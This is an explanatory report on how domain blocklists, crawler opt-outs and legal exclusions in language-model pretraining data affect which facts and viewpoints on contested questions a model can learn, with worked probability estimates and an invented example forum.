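# What Domain Blocklists in Pretraining Data Remove from a Language Model's Picture of Contested Questions

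## What is a domain blocklist, and what does it assume?

A domain blocklist is a list of websites whose pages a developer leaves out of the text used to train a language model. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web. A domain is a website's registered address, such as example.org, and all the pages under it. Listing example.org excludes all of its pages, whatever they say. Developers list sites that carry pornography, malware or hate, sites whose owners refuse AI crawlers, and sites ruled out by a law or a credibility rating.

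Blocking a domain also removes any harmless or useful pages it holds. Developers who accept this loss are in effect assuming that anything worth knowing on those pages also appears elsewhere. That assumption seems safe for a fact like the boiling point of water, but less safe for a dialect or for a political opinion whose holders mostly write on a handful of sites.

### From web page to trained model

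Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, usually starts from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) reported that the archive held around 250 billion pages and was growing by 3 to 5 billion a month.

Each archived page is raw code, so software first extracts the readable text and drops the menus, adverts and footers. Filters then remove spam, pages in the wrong language, and whatever the developer finds objectionable. Deduplication deletes repeated copies. Together, these steps remove most of the pages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open model whose data started as 252.6 billion pages. Filtering left 38.7 billion, deduplication left 9.7 billion, and the final training mix drew on 3.15 billion, about one in eighty of the original pages.

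Software then splits the remaining text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The error is about 0.7 if that probability was one in two, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average error. A page outside the corpus doesn't affect that average, and nothing in the remaining text shows that it is missing. Later stages, called post-training, turn the pretrained model into an assistant.

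A domain blocklist does its work near the start. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, ran theirs before text extraction, so that their computers spent no effort on pages they would discard anyway. In a recent thirteen-stage pipeline, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026), in *FLUX*, look up each page's registered domain and reject the page on an exact match, before any analysis of its content. Ettinger and colleagues extracted the text first and filtered addresses afterwards, but the order makes no difference to the decision, which rests on the address alone. (Many pipelines also reject addresses that contain certain words. Such a rule can strike a single page of a site, so it is not a domain blocklist, though reports often count the two together.)

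The order of blocking and deduplication matters. Suppose a small site reprints a newspaper article. If the developer blocks the newspaper first, the reprint survives. If deduplication comes first and keeps only the newspaper's copy, blocking the newspaper removes the article entirely. This can happen when developers apply a blocklist to a corpus that somebody else has already cleaned. For example, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, took two existing web corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2, and removed the sites that had since refused popular AI crawlers. FineWeb had already been deduplicated.

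### One site under four filters

Fenforum.example is an invented site where people in one farming district write about floods, council votes, football and a planned wind farm. Users abuse migrants on 50 of its 1,000 pages, and the other 950 are unobjectionable. A document-level filter, meaning a rule or classifier that judges each page by its own text, treats this site very differently from a domain blocklist. The top row of the table follows from the definition of a blocklist. The other rows use made-up numbers to illustrate the kind of mistake each filter makes. The retention rate is the share of documents of a given kind that the filter keeps.

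| Filter | Basis of the decision | Objectionable pages removed (of 50) | Other pages removed (of 950) | Retention rate of the other pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain blocklist | The site's address | 50 | 950 | 0% |
| Word list | Forbidden words in the text | 30 | 60 | 94% |
| Harm classifier | A score for the whole text | 40 | 20 | 98% |
| Quality filter | Resemblance to well-edited text | 15 | 380 | 60% |

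A word list misses abuse written in polite language, and it deletes a nurse's page explaining a sexual infection. Real lists make this kind of mistake. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) found that the word "bitch" appeared throughout one collection of historical newspapers, always referring to a female dog or some other animal.

A harm classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to score text, so it can take some context into account. It can still make errors. The one Arnett and colleagues tried gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters. They used it on scanned historical documents, but it was made for modern web text, so their result probably overstates the problem on ordinary web pages.

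Quality filters serve a different purpose from harm filters and are a poor substitute for them. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, trained a quality filter to select text resembling pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. It removed 45 percent of the sentences in their sample but kept 69 percent of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful.

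The table doesn't show where the mistakes fall. The blocklist's 950 mistakes all affect the people of one district, whereas a classifier that wrongly deletes 2 percent of good pages spreads its errors over millions of sites. The spread is uneven, because the classifier wrongly flags some groups' writing more often, but most communities keep most of their pages.

### Why developers drop whole sites

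Blocklists save money, which is the usual argument for them, but the saving is small for a developer who can afford to train a large model. In the pipeline of Ettinger and colleagues, the address filters took 1.68 percent of the time spent on cleaning web pages, and the quality classifiers took 24.58 percent. If the classifiers ran last, on the 38.7 billion pages still in the pool, they needed roughly 95 times as much computing per page as the filters. The whole cleaning step cost about $11,300, so the classifiers' share was near $2,800, while the team puts the cost of training its larger model at $2.75 million. Better classifiers take longer to run. Gowtham and colleagues needed 1,290 minutes to score 100 billion tokens with a small neural network of the BERT type, and 30 minutes with a simpler word-based classifier. Even so, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study that removed text on unwanted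 topics, reports that its neural classifier used only 0.83 percent as much computing as training did, because a quick search for suspicious terms had already cleared nine pages in ten.

The predictability of a blocklist matters more. An address is either on the list or not, whereas a classifier needs a threshold, and Gowtham and colleagues had to test a range of settings before choosing theirs.

A list is also easy to audit, because a person can read it. Penedo and colleagues tried theirs on 832 million pages and inspected by hand every entry with more than 4,000 matches. They found blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites that should not have been on the list. There were fewer than a hundred of these, but they accounted for a significant part of everything the list removed. The check was quick, but it caught mistakes only for big sites. Small sites listed by mistake stayed on the list,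 and their content is the least likely to be duplicated elsewhere.

Another reason the same team filtered by web address was that they worried classifiers delete too much writing by minorities and word lists delete legal and medical pages. They thought filtering by address was more neutral.

A blocklist can also remove material that classifiers miss, such as a site that promotes hatred in courteous prose. The evidence that classifiers miss a lot is indirect but fairly strong: of the sentences that one classifier marked as harmful in Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, a second classifier marked only 35.8 percent. But a blocklist misses everything on unlisted sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers blocked unwanted domains and still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. They sorted that text into 200 clusters by topic and deleted the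 clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT, a method that does not distinguish propaganda from its rebuttals.

Blocking a site because its owner has opted out requires none of these arguments. An opt-out is a site owner's refusal of AI crawlers, usually given in a small file called robots.txt. The owner objects to the use of the site, whatever its pages say, so a filter that reads pages could not enforce the opt-out.

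### The redundancy assumption

All these reasons concern the content the developer wants to remove. The case for also removing the other 950 pages depends on the redundancy assumption, which is that the remaining domains repeat what an excluded domain says often enough for a model to learn it. One copy elsewhere on the web may not be enough, and the number needed depends on the model and on what it has to learn. The matching step does not check whether enough copies remain.

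A developer can make the assumption true by adding the blocked sources back from separate collections. Penedo and colleagues blocked Wikipedia and several other respected sources because they expected users of their corpus to do this. For other exclusions, the assumption remains a conjecture. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) used a version of it to explain why their models' general-knowledge scores held up without the sites that refuse crawlers. They suggested that many smaller publishers make up for the large ones that have left, and that republished articles and other sources carry the same facts. This explanation of their scores is plausible, but it covers only facts, and the assumption combines three claims.

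The claim about facts is the easiest to satisfy, because a fact stays the same however it is worded. If fenforum.example reports that the river reached 4.2 metres in January, the same figure in a water authority's table can replace it.

The claim about ways of writing is that the remaining sites contain enough text in the same dialect or style as the blocked sites. Reworded versions of the blocked text can't supply this. A journalist who rewrites a forum post in standard English keeps what the post reported but loses its grammar and vocabulary, so replacement text has to come from other people who write the same way.

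The claim about viewpoints is that the remaining sites still present a position with its holders' reasons, and in roughly its former proportion to rival positions. From the sentence "Some residents oppose the wind farm", a model can learn that opponents exist, but not what their arguments are or whether they make up a tenth of the district or half of it. So a viewpoint can pass a test that counts copies and still have far too small a share of the text.

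For the invented forum, one of the three claims could easily be true while another is false. The flood levels are in official tables, a few opponents of the wind farm also write to the regional paper, and only the forum's users write in the local dialect.

### Contested questions and two kinds of calibration

Viewpoints matter most on contested questions, meaning those that divide the public politically. Some are questions of fact that evidence can settle, such as whether violent crime rose last year, while others are questions of value or policy that it cannot, such as whether the state should permit assisted dying. People often argue about both at once, but a model can do well on one kind and badly on the other, so each should be measured separately.

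Factual calibration is agreement between a model's confidence, stated or implied, and how often it is right. If a model gives a thousand answers with 80 percent confidence, about 800 should be correct. Opinion calibration is agreement between the spread of views that a model reports or assumes and the spread that surveys measure among people. If 60 percent of the public supports assisted dying and 40 percent opposes it, a model that puts the split at 90 to 10 is off by 30 percentage points, even if it describes the law accurately.

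Training on an unfiltered crawl would not guarantee opinion calibration either, because people who write online are not a random sample of the public, and a few prolific sites can make a rare opinion look common. Removing such a site might bring a model's estimate closer to the survey figure. Experiments are needed to determine whether exclusion improves or worsens calibration.

### Direct evidence and evidence by analogy

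Few experiments address domain blocklists directly. Most studies of filtering test word lists or classifiers. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and datasets and sorted the methods for removing harmful text into eight groups. They listed only one model, Falcon, under website blacklists. This is an undercount, since Arnett and colleagues report that FineWeb and the training data for Meta's Llama 3 also used such lists. The seven filters that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested in their own experiments were two word lists, three classifiers and two quality filters. A year earlier, Albalak and colleagues had complained of "limited studies on the effects of these filters", referring to filters of every type.

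*Deep Ignorance* uses "blocklist" to mean a list of terms. Its filter checks each document's text against the list and sends documents with enough matches to a classifier, but it doesn't exclude any website because of its address. A reader who took the study's results as evidence about domain blocklists would misunderstand what the experiment removed.

Evidence from other kinds of filters is still useful if we separate the question of which text a filter removes from the question of how losing that text affects the model. The answer to the first depends on the filter. One of Stranisci and Hardmeier's word lists removed 4.2 percent of the mentions of Western women in their sample and 2.3 percent of the mentions of Western men, largely because the list is full of sexual terms. We can't infer from this what a list of addresses would remove. But training proceeds in the same way whether text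 was removed because of its address or because it contained a forbidden word. Experiments on the effects of missing text can therefore apply to domain blocklists, provided that the missing text resembles what a blocklist would have removed, including the loss of nearly everything from one source at once.

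## Which sites do the lists in use remove?

The best-documented harm list consists almost entirely of pornographic sites and removes less than 1% of web pages. Opt-outs can remove several times as much text, and popular sites are the most likely to opt out. Some laws also keep developers away from certain sites. Ratings of news outlets' credibility could supply further lists, though there is less evidence that developers use them. These exclusions affect contested questions to different degrees, because pornographic sites and national newspapers publish very different material.

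### From school filter to training filter

The blocklist that developers call the Toulouse or UT1 list began as a way to keep students off unsuitable websites. Fabrice Prigent maintains it at the Université Toulouse Capitole in France. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes it as a collection of lists on themes such as adult content, gambling and blogs, which schools use to control internet access. People and automated programs contribute entries, and Prigent updates the collection two or three times a week. The adult list had about 3.7 million entries at the time.

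In 2023, Penedo and colleagues used ten categories from the collection to build RefinedWeb, the web corpus behind the Falcon models. By then the adult list had grown to about 4.5 million entries, and the ten categories had about 4.6 million in all.

| Category | What it covers | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| adult | Erotica and pornography | 4,516,478 |
| phishing | Phishing and malware | 42,445 |
| dating | Dating sites | 3,829 |
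| gambling | Online casinos | 1,365 |
| filehosting | Sites that host files, videos, pictures or music | 909 |
| ddos | Sites related to attacks that overload servers | 421 |
| agressif | Hate, racism and similar content | 390 |
| chat | Online chat | 244 |
| mixed adult | Sites with some adult content | 153 |
| arjel | Gambling sites regulated in France | 69 |

Adult sites account for 98.9 percent of the entries, and the hate category for about one entry in 11,700. But the number of entries is a poor guide to the amount of text, since one busy forum can contain more text than thousands of abandoned porn sites.

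What a blocklist removes also depends on which of its categories a developer applies. The Toulouse collection also has categories for religious associations, astrology, banks and AI, according to the blocklist menu in OpenWrt, a free operating system for internet routers. A developer who applied the whole collection would lose what the listed religious associations write about their own beliefs, but Penedo's team left that category out.

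The team tested the uncorrected list on 832 million pages, and it matched 6.04 million, or 0.73 percent. The entry with the most matches accounted for 79,000 of them. After the team corrected the list by hand, it removes noticeably less.

The threshold for that hand check, 4,000 matches, was high. The Olmo 3 developers started with 252.6 billion pages, about 300 times as many as were in the test. If the test pages were typical of that pool, a site would need roughly 1.2 million pages in it to be checked, counting repeated captures of the same page separately. Many local newspapers and health charities have fewer than that.

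Besides Wikipedia, Penedo and colleagues blocked other respected sources, including Reddit, Hacker News, Stack Exchange and GitHub, partly to show that ordinary web pages alone could be enough to train a good model. For contested questions, losing Reddit probably matters more than losing the 390 hate sites, because Reddit contains an enormous amount of political argument. Developers who combine RefinedWeb with a Reddit collection get this material back, but the team trained its RefinedWeb-only research models without it.

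### Lists with less documentation

FineWeb, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens, reuses part of RefinedWeb's setup. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes the blocklist in a single clause, as a filter that removes adult content. FineWeb's multilingual successor uses the same filter. According to *FineWeb2* (2025), the developers applied the blocklist before they separated English from other languages, so one list filters text in more than 1,800 languages. Small languages tend to have few large sites, so a check of only the frequently matched entries would rarely catch a mistake that affects one of these languages.

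For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues combined the RefinedWeb and FineWeb lists. Their address filter, which also rejects addresses containing certain words, removed roughly 1 percent of the pool. All their rule-based steps together removed 76 percent, so harm lists account for very little of the web data left out of the corpus.

A much longer list comes from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. *WanJuan-CC* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes an English corpus whose developers blocked about 13 million domains they considered unsafe and compiled a list of 36,289 unsafe words. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) gives the same word count and the same approximate number of domains, so InternLM2's developers almost certainly used the same lists. Jin and colleagues don't explain what made a domain unsafe or how many entries fall into each category. Blocking only porn sites would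 hardly affect a model's picture of contested questions, but outsiders can't tell whether the list also includes a few hundred political sites, which could be enough to affect it.

They applied the list after deduplication, which favoured the most recent copy of a text, so an article could disappear entirely if its latest copy was on a blocked site.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed known adult domains, sites likely to hold a lot of personal information, and domains ranked as harmful under "a variety of Meta safety standards". The rule about personal information presumably targets directories of names and addresses, but a broad version could also remove local forums or archives of court records. The phrase about safety standards is too vague to show which other kinds of sites were removed.

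### Mistakes and broad categories

Prigent warns in the Toulouse list's documentation that "mistakes may exist" and asks users to report them by email. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (Plonka, Palacio and Perouli, 2025) tested the list's malware section and two other lists of dangerous domains on a week of traffic from a network that serves research and education institutions. Users looked up 236 domain names that were on the Toulouse list. Only 27 of these were also on the second list, and none were on the third. The lists rarely gave a reason for an entry, and one curator kept blocking a popular domain that another made sure to allow.

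This disagreement doesn't show which list is wrong, and some of it comes from different definitions of a threat. The test also left out the adult section, which supplies nearly all of RefinedWeb's entries.

Older studies of web filters give a rough idea of how often such lists block harmless sites. Rowe and King (2015), in *An Investigation into the Performance of UK Internet Providers' Web Filters*, compared what British internet and mobile providers blocked with what they said they meant to block. Depending on the provider, the filters wrongly blocked 2 to 6 percent of the tested addresses and wrongly let through 30 to 82 percent. News outlets had already reported blocks on sexual-health blogs, charities, addiction-support sites and political sites. *Setting the Public Agenda for Online Health Search*, an older white paper, explains that filters may block health information, particularly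 about sexuality, because they cannot perfectly separate pornography from other material. The British providers relied on commercial filters, so their error rates may not apply to the Toulouse list, but the same kinds of site are probably at risk.

Some of these blocks may have been intended. Two of the mobile providers used a filter with categories for pornography, hate and sex advice, and a page on contraception would count as sex advice.

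The harm lists with published categories are not political lists. None of RefinedWeb's ten categories is a party, a cause or an ideology. The lists affect contested questions mainly when an adult list mistakenly includes sites about abortion, sex education or transgender health, or when a category is broad. The hate category is the most political, because someone has to decide when a site that opposes immigration counts as a hate site, and the published description gives no criterion. The only count of mistakes in RefinedWeb's list, fewer than a hundred, covers large sites and isn't broken down by subject.

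### Sites that refuse AI crawlers

Opt-outs affect contested questions more directly, because many of the sites that refuse AI crawlers publish news and debate. Few sites refused them before 2023. That year OpenAI introduced GPTBot and Google introduced Google-Extended, names that a site owner can list in robots.txt to refuse collection for AI.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) tracked crawling restrictions on sites in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three pretraining corpora. The study used monthly copies of robots.txt files for about 14,000 domains from the Wayback Machine, a web archive. It counted a domain's text as restricted if the domain's file completely blocked at least one of the crawlers run by major AI developers or web archives. Restricted text rose from about 1 percent of the tokens in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 percent by April 2024. On the largest domains,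 the share rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent within a year. News sites, forums and social media accounted for most of the increase.

These figures show what a developer would lose by honouring every refusal, which is more than most would lose in practice. Site owners refuse some companies far more often than others. On the largest domains in C4, refusals of OpenAI's crawlers covered 25.9 percent of the tokens, compared with 13.3 percent for Common Crawl's and 4.1 percent for Meta's. A developer who honours only the refusals addressed to its own crawler may therefore keep most of the restricted text.

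A crawler that obeys robots.txt stops visiting a site when the owner refuses it, but the pages it collected earlier stay in the archive. *Apertus*, the report on a fully open Swiss model, describes removing those pages too. The developers ranked domains by how much text they contributed to FineWeb and FineWeb-2, and took the top million for English and the top million for other languages. In January 2025 they downloaded each site's current robots.txt. If it blocked any of the AI crawlers on their list, they deleted the blocked content from every crawl between 2013 and 2024.

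This removed about 8 percent of the team's English tokens and 4 percent of its multilingual tokens. The English figure fits the forecast by Longpre and colleagues that refusals would cover another 2 to 4 percent of tokens by April 2025, although the two teams studied different corpora. If a newspaper closed its whole site to AI crawlers in 2024, the training text would lose more than a decade of its articles, including those it had let anyone crawl when they were published.

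The team checked only the top million sites and kept the text of any site whose robots.txt file they could not retrieve. RefinedWeb alone drew on 33 million domains, so the check would not cover most sites in a similar corpus, though the top million supply a large share of the text. Retroactive filtering therefore mainly affects large sites that are still online, unlike the uncorrected mistakes on a harm list, which mainly affect small ones.

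### Who decides to opt out

An opt-out doesn't always reflect a decision by the site's owner. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) compared the robots.txt files of 3.4 million sites under the national domains of Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany with the templates that web platforms and hosting companies use. Between 0.7 and 3.8 percent of the sites opted out, depending on the country. Default settings chosen by platforms and hosting companies produced between 15 and 78 percent of these opt-outs.

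Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, accounts for most of the Czech cases. In August or September 2026, it added a line to its shops' files that allows search engines and refuses AI training unless the shop's owner changes the setting. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82 to 0.84 percent. Where owners must switch the refusal on themselves, at most 2.1 percent of any one company's sites use it.

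Online shops publish little about contested questions, so this change removes almost nothing that a model could learn about those questions. But a company that hosts blogs or forums could make the same change. A developer who filtered retroactively would then lose years of writing by that company's users, most of whom had never made a choice about AI.

Lawenda found that sites on a ranking of popular domains opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked ones. Of the 131 German sites in the ranking's top 10,000, 31 percent opted out. This helps explain how opt-outs by a small percentage of sites can remove a much larger percentage of the text.

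Refusals also remove sites before any developer filters the data, because Common Crawl obeys robots.txt and rarely archives sites that refuse its crawler. In a random sample of registered Slovak domains, 2.75 percent of the reachable sites missing from Common Crawl's recent records had refused its crawler, compared with 0.35 percent of those present. The losses the Apertus team reports exclude pages that Common Crawl never collected.

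### Exclusion by law or credibility rating

European Union law requires developers to honour opt-outs. According to Lawenda, copyright law lets developers mine text they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has reserved this use in machine-readable form, and the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect such reservations. The law is unsettled on whether a platform's default counts as the rights holder's decision.

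China's security standard for generative AI services instructs developers not to use a source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful. The rule explicitly covers training data, and because Chinese law treats some political speech as illegal, it can exclude a site for its politics. Much like a domain blocklist, it removes whole sources. On fenforum.example, the invented forum from earlier, 50 of the 1,000 pages, or exactly 5 percent, contain abuse. If that abuse counted as illegal, one more such page would rule out the whole site, including its 950 harmless pages. The standard doesn't name sites, so it can't be used to determine which ones Chinese developers have dropped.

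The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers how companies collect training data. Companies that sign it promise to keep their crawlers away from sites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistent, commercial-scale copyright infringers. Most of what those sites hold exists elsewhere in its original form, but the original may be behind a paywall, so the corpus could end up with no copy.

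EU sanctions ban Russian state outlets such as RT and Sputnik from broadcasting and distributing their content in the EU. Lawmakers did not write the sanctions as rules about training data. A developer might still drop these sites, but the descriptions of the address filters for RefinedWeb, FineWeb and Olmo 3 don't mention sanctions.

Those descriptions don't mention credibility ratings for news sites either. A filter based on such ratings would be easy to add, since ready-made lists exist. For example, the OpenWrt menu that includes the Toulouse categories also offers another collection with a "fakenews" option. Such a list would affect contested questions far more directly than a list of porn sites, because it would select sites by what they publish about current events. Meta's reference to harmful domains is vague enough to cover sites with low credibility ratings, but it isn't evidence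 that the company used such ratings.

### What the leading laboratories disclose

*A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) lists domain blocklists among the simple rules that developers use most widely to clean pretraining data, and warns that they may exclude a lot of text by mistake. Developers disclose their filtering much less often. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports and found no account of harm filtering for ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek-V3, xAI's Grok-2 and Amazon's Nova. Google's report on Gemini mentions safety filtering "based on our policies". Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that developers now tend not to release their filtering scripts and results, and that recent reports describe filtering only in generic terms.

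*Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus, had already documented this secrecy when it compiled what was publicly known about other companies' data. It reports that "next to nothing" was known about Claude's pretraining data. It also reports that Meta excluded certain sites from Llama 2's data because they contained personal information, but that Meta didn't name the sites.

The newest models in Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey date from around the end of 2024, so it cannot show what the leading companies exclude or disclose in 2026. Fully open projects are easier to examine. For example, the Apertus team released the code for its data pipeline and its filtering tools, so an outsider can check whether the opt-out rule would remove a particular site.

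## When does a fact survive the removal of its sites?

A fact survives the removal of a website if enough copies of it remain on other sites. A fact that hundreds of sites repeat will almost certainly survive, but survival is much less certain for a fact that appears on only one site, or only on the kinds of sites that developers remove.

### The chance that every copy disappears

Suppose k sites carry a fact, and a developer removes each site with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that all the copies disappear is q^k. Fan and colleagues found that sites refusing AI crawlers held 8 percent of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, so 0.08 is a reasonable first value for q. The chance of losing every copy is then 8 percent for a fact with one copy and 0.08^5, or about 3 in a million, for a fact with five.

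But copies of a fact often sit on similar sites, and similar sites tend to have similar rules for AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), a study of robots.txt files, found that 60.0 percent of the reputable news sites with such a file refused at least one AI crawler. If a developer honours all these refusals and the five copies are all in reputable newspapers, q is about 0.6. The chance of losing all five is then 0.6^5, or about 8 percent, which is about the same as the chance of losing a single copy on an average site.

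| Where the copies are | Copies (k) | Chance of removal (q) | Chance that all disappear | Average number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites of many kinds | 5 | 0.08 | 3 in a million | 4.6 |
| One average site | 1 | 0.08 | 8% | 0.92 |
| Newspapers | 5 | 0.6 | 8% | 2 |
| One newspaper | 1 | 0.6 | 60% | 0.4 |

A value of 0.6 is high, because a developer who honours only the refusals addressed to its own crawler would lose fewer newspapers. But newspapers can be more closely linked than the formula assumes. If one company owns all five papers and sets one policy for them, the chance of losing every copy is 60 percent, the same as for one paper. A copy on a different kind of site greatly reduces the risk. With four copies in independent newspapers and one on an average site, the chance of losing all five falls to about 1 percent.

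The share of text that a developer removes is therefore a poor guide to how many facts disappear. Two developers could each remove about 8 percent of a corpus in which every fact has five copies. If the first removes sites at random, it loses about 3 facts in a million. If the second removes 60 percent of the sites on a tenth of all subjects and 2.2 percent of the sites on everything else, it loses nearly 8 facts in a thousand, about 2,400 times as many, and almost all of them concern that tenth of subjects.

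Harm lists remove so few pages that most facts should survive. Facts about subjects such as sexual health are more at risk, because the lists may block harmless sites by mistake.

Opt-outs could also favour false stories over their corrections. Only 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites in *Is Misinformation More Open?* refused an AI crawler. A false story on five misinformation sites would have about a 6 in a million chance of disappearing, compared with 8 percent for a correction in five reputable newspapers. A famous false story usually attracts far more than five corrections, but one about a small town may attract none.

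### How many copies a model needs

The formula is too optimistic in treating a fact as safe if one copy remains, as *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) shows. The team took trivia questions, such as where the poet Dante was born, and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, here Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, one of the largest open models of the time, answered about 25 percent of the questions correctly when ten documents matched, and more than 55 percent when 10,000 did. Only a third of the matching documents the team sampled contained enough information to answer the question, so ten matches probably represent three or four statements of the fact.

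By these figures, accuracy rises about 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents. If the gain is steady, removing 8 percent of the copies lowers accuracy by less than half a point, and removing 60 percent lowers it by about 4 points. This supports the redundancy assumption for common facts, since accuracy hardly changes when 10,000 copies are reduced to 9,200.

For a fact that a model can only just learn, thinning is more dangerous. Suppose the model needs five copies, and ten newspapers carry the fact, each with a 0.6 chance of removal. The chance that all ten copies disappear is 0.6 percent, but the chance that fewer than five remain is 63 percent. If each newspaper's chance of removal were 0.08, the chance that fewer than five remain would be about 4 in 100,000.

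A correlation between copies and accuracy doesn't prove that missing copies cause wrong answers, because questions about rare facts might be harder. But Kandpal and colleagues found that people who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, which is evidence against that explanation. They also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the web corpus C4, then trained another without the documents that matched a sample of questions, about 30 percent of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents, but only a little on the rest, because the first model usually got those wrong too.

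A small model loses little when the only copy of a fact is removed, since it probably wouldn't have learned the fact anyway. The facts most at risk have just enough copies to be learned before the removal and too few after it. Larger models seem to need fewer copies. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) looked at how models internally represent relations such as a country and its currency. Two models with 6 and 7 billion parameters needed far less exposure than one with 1 billion to represent a relation in a simple, consistent way. The comparison covers only three models and doesn't measure recall directly. But if the pattern holds, a large model loses more than a small one when a site full of rare facts is excluded, because the large model could have learned them.

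There is no sharp frequency threshold above which a model retains a fact. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that, from early in training, a fact's frequency strongly predicted whether the open model OLMo could recall it. Yet the models in *LMEnt* (2025) learned some facts that appeared only 1 to 10 times in their training data, and forgot some that appeared more than 1,000 times.

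An exposure is one reading of a fact during training, so a model that reads the same page ten times has ten exposures from one copy. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people so that they could control the number of exposures. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. These figures describe how much a full model can hold, not how many exposures it needs to learn a single fact. But they suggest that a developer could partly make up for lost copies by training more often on the remaining ones, provided at least one remains.

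The same experiments provide an argument for blocklists. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their useful text with seven times as much junk. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. At 1,000 exposures, the loss from that same baseline was a factor of 1.3. Junk therefore interferes most with learning rare facts, and removing worthless sites could help a model learn them from the sites that remain. But when they put a special marker before the useful text, the loss at 100 exposures fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. They compare the marker to a domain name such as wikipedia.org at the start of each paragraph. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit of a blocklist by labelling pages with their source instead of dropping sites.

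Copies of a fact in other languages are poor substitutes for the ones a blocklist removes. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) added invented facts to the training text of bilingual models, such as the fact that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They varied how often each fact appeared in each language, from never to 1,000 times. When they asked a small English–Arabic model about a fact in one language, a copy in the other language helped only 0.9 percent as much as a copy in the same language. In a model with 7 billion parameters the figure was 5.9 percent, so it took about 17 copies in the other language to match one in the language of the question. If a developer removes the only English reports of a strike in Cairo, dozens of Arabic reports may do little for a user who asks about it in English. The largest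 current models may transfer more, since the figure rose with size.

### How much text remains after opt-outs

Fan and colleagues measured how much text from three well-known sites remained in FineWeb-Edu after they removed every site that refused AI crawlers. The three sites included medicalxpress.com, which publishes medical news, and stackexchange.com, which hosts questions and answers, many about programming. The researchers looked for documents that shared 50 consecutive words or word pieces with a page from one of the three sites.

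| Source of the shared text | Matching documents before removal | After removal | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| nytimes.com | 0.354% | 0.267% | 25% |
| medicalxpress.com | 0.702% | 0.637% | 9% |
| stackexchange.com | 0.539% | 0.348% | 35% |

The percentages are based on counts of documents that share some text with the *New York Times*, so they don't show that three quarters of its articles survive on other sites. Suppose a newspaper has published 100 articles, and other sites have reprinted one of them 300 times. Removing the newspaper's site cuts the number of matching documents from 400 to 300, a fall of 25 percent, but 99 of the 100 articles are gone.

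Even a matching document may preserve only a paragraph of the original. In one example from Fan and colleagues, an entertainment site quotes only a passage from a billionaire's opinion piece about nature conservation. In another, a personal blog reposts a *Times* article about a quantum computing laboratory, so the blog can substitute for the article.

Medicalxpress.com lost so little because much of its matching text came from other sources. Examples include a Stanford University announcement about a blood test for chronic fatigue syndrome and an Associated Press report on the first pneumonia cases in Wuhan, both of which other sites had republished. Stack Exchange is the opposite case. The text it still shares with other sites is mainly material its users quoted, such as a passage by the computer scientist Donald Knuth and some lines from Poe's "The Raven". Removing Stack Exchange therefore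 mainly puts at risk the answers that users wrote themselves.

The overlap figures are consistent with the idea that republished articles make up for the lost sites, but they can't show which facts survived.

### News agencies and copied news

A study of French journalism gives a better idea of how many copies a news story has. For *The Production of Information in an Online World*, Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017) collected everything that 86 French news outlets published online in 2013, along with Reuters' reports in French, for a total of about 2.55 million documents. They used software to group documents about the same event and then search each group for passages that outlets had copied word for word.

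Copying was fast and widespread. A quarter of the stories appeared on a second outlet within four minutes. Only 32.6 percent of the text about events that several outlets covered was original. Much of the rest came from news agencies such as Agence France-Presse, which sell their reports to newspapers and broadcasters. The average event involved 15 outlets and 34 documents.

Removing sites is unlikely to eliminate a fact about such events. If 15 outlets carry a fact and each has a 0.6 chance of removal, the chance that all 15 are removed is about 1 in 2,000, and on average six remain. The true number of sources may be higher, because the software detected only word-for-word copying and would miss reports that journalists had rewritten.

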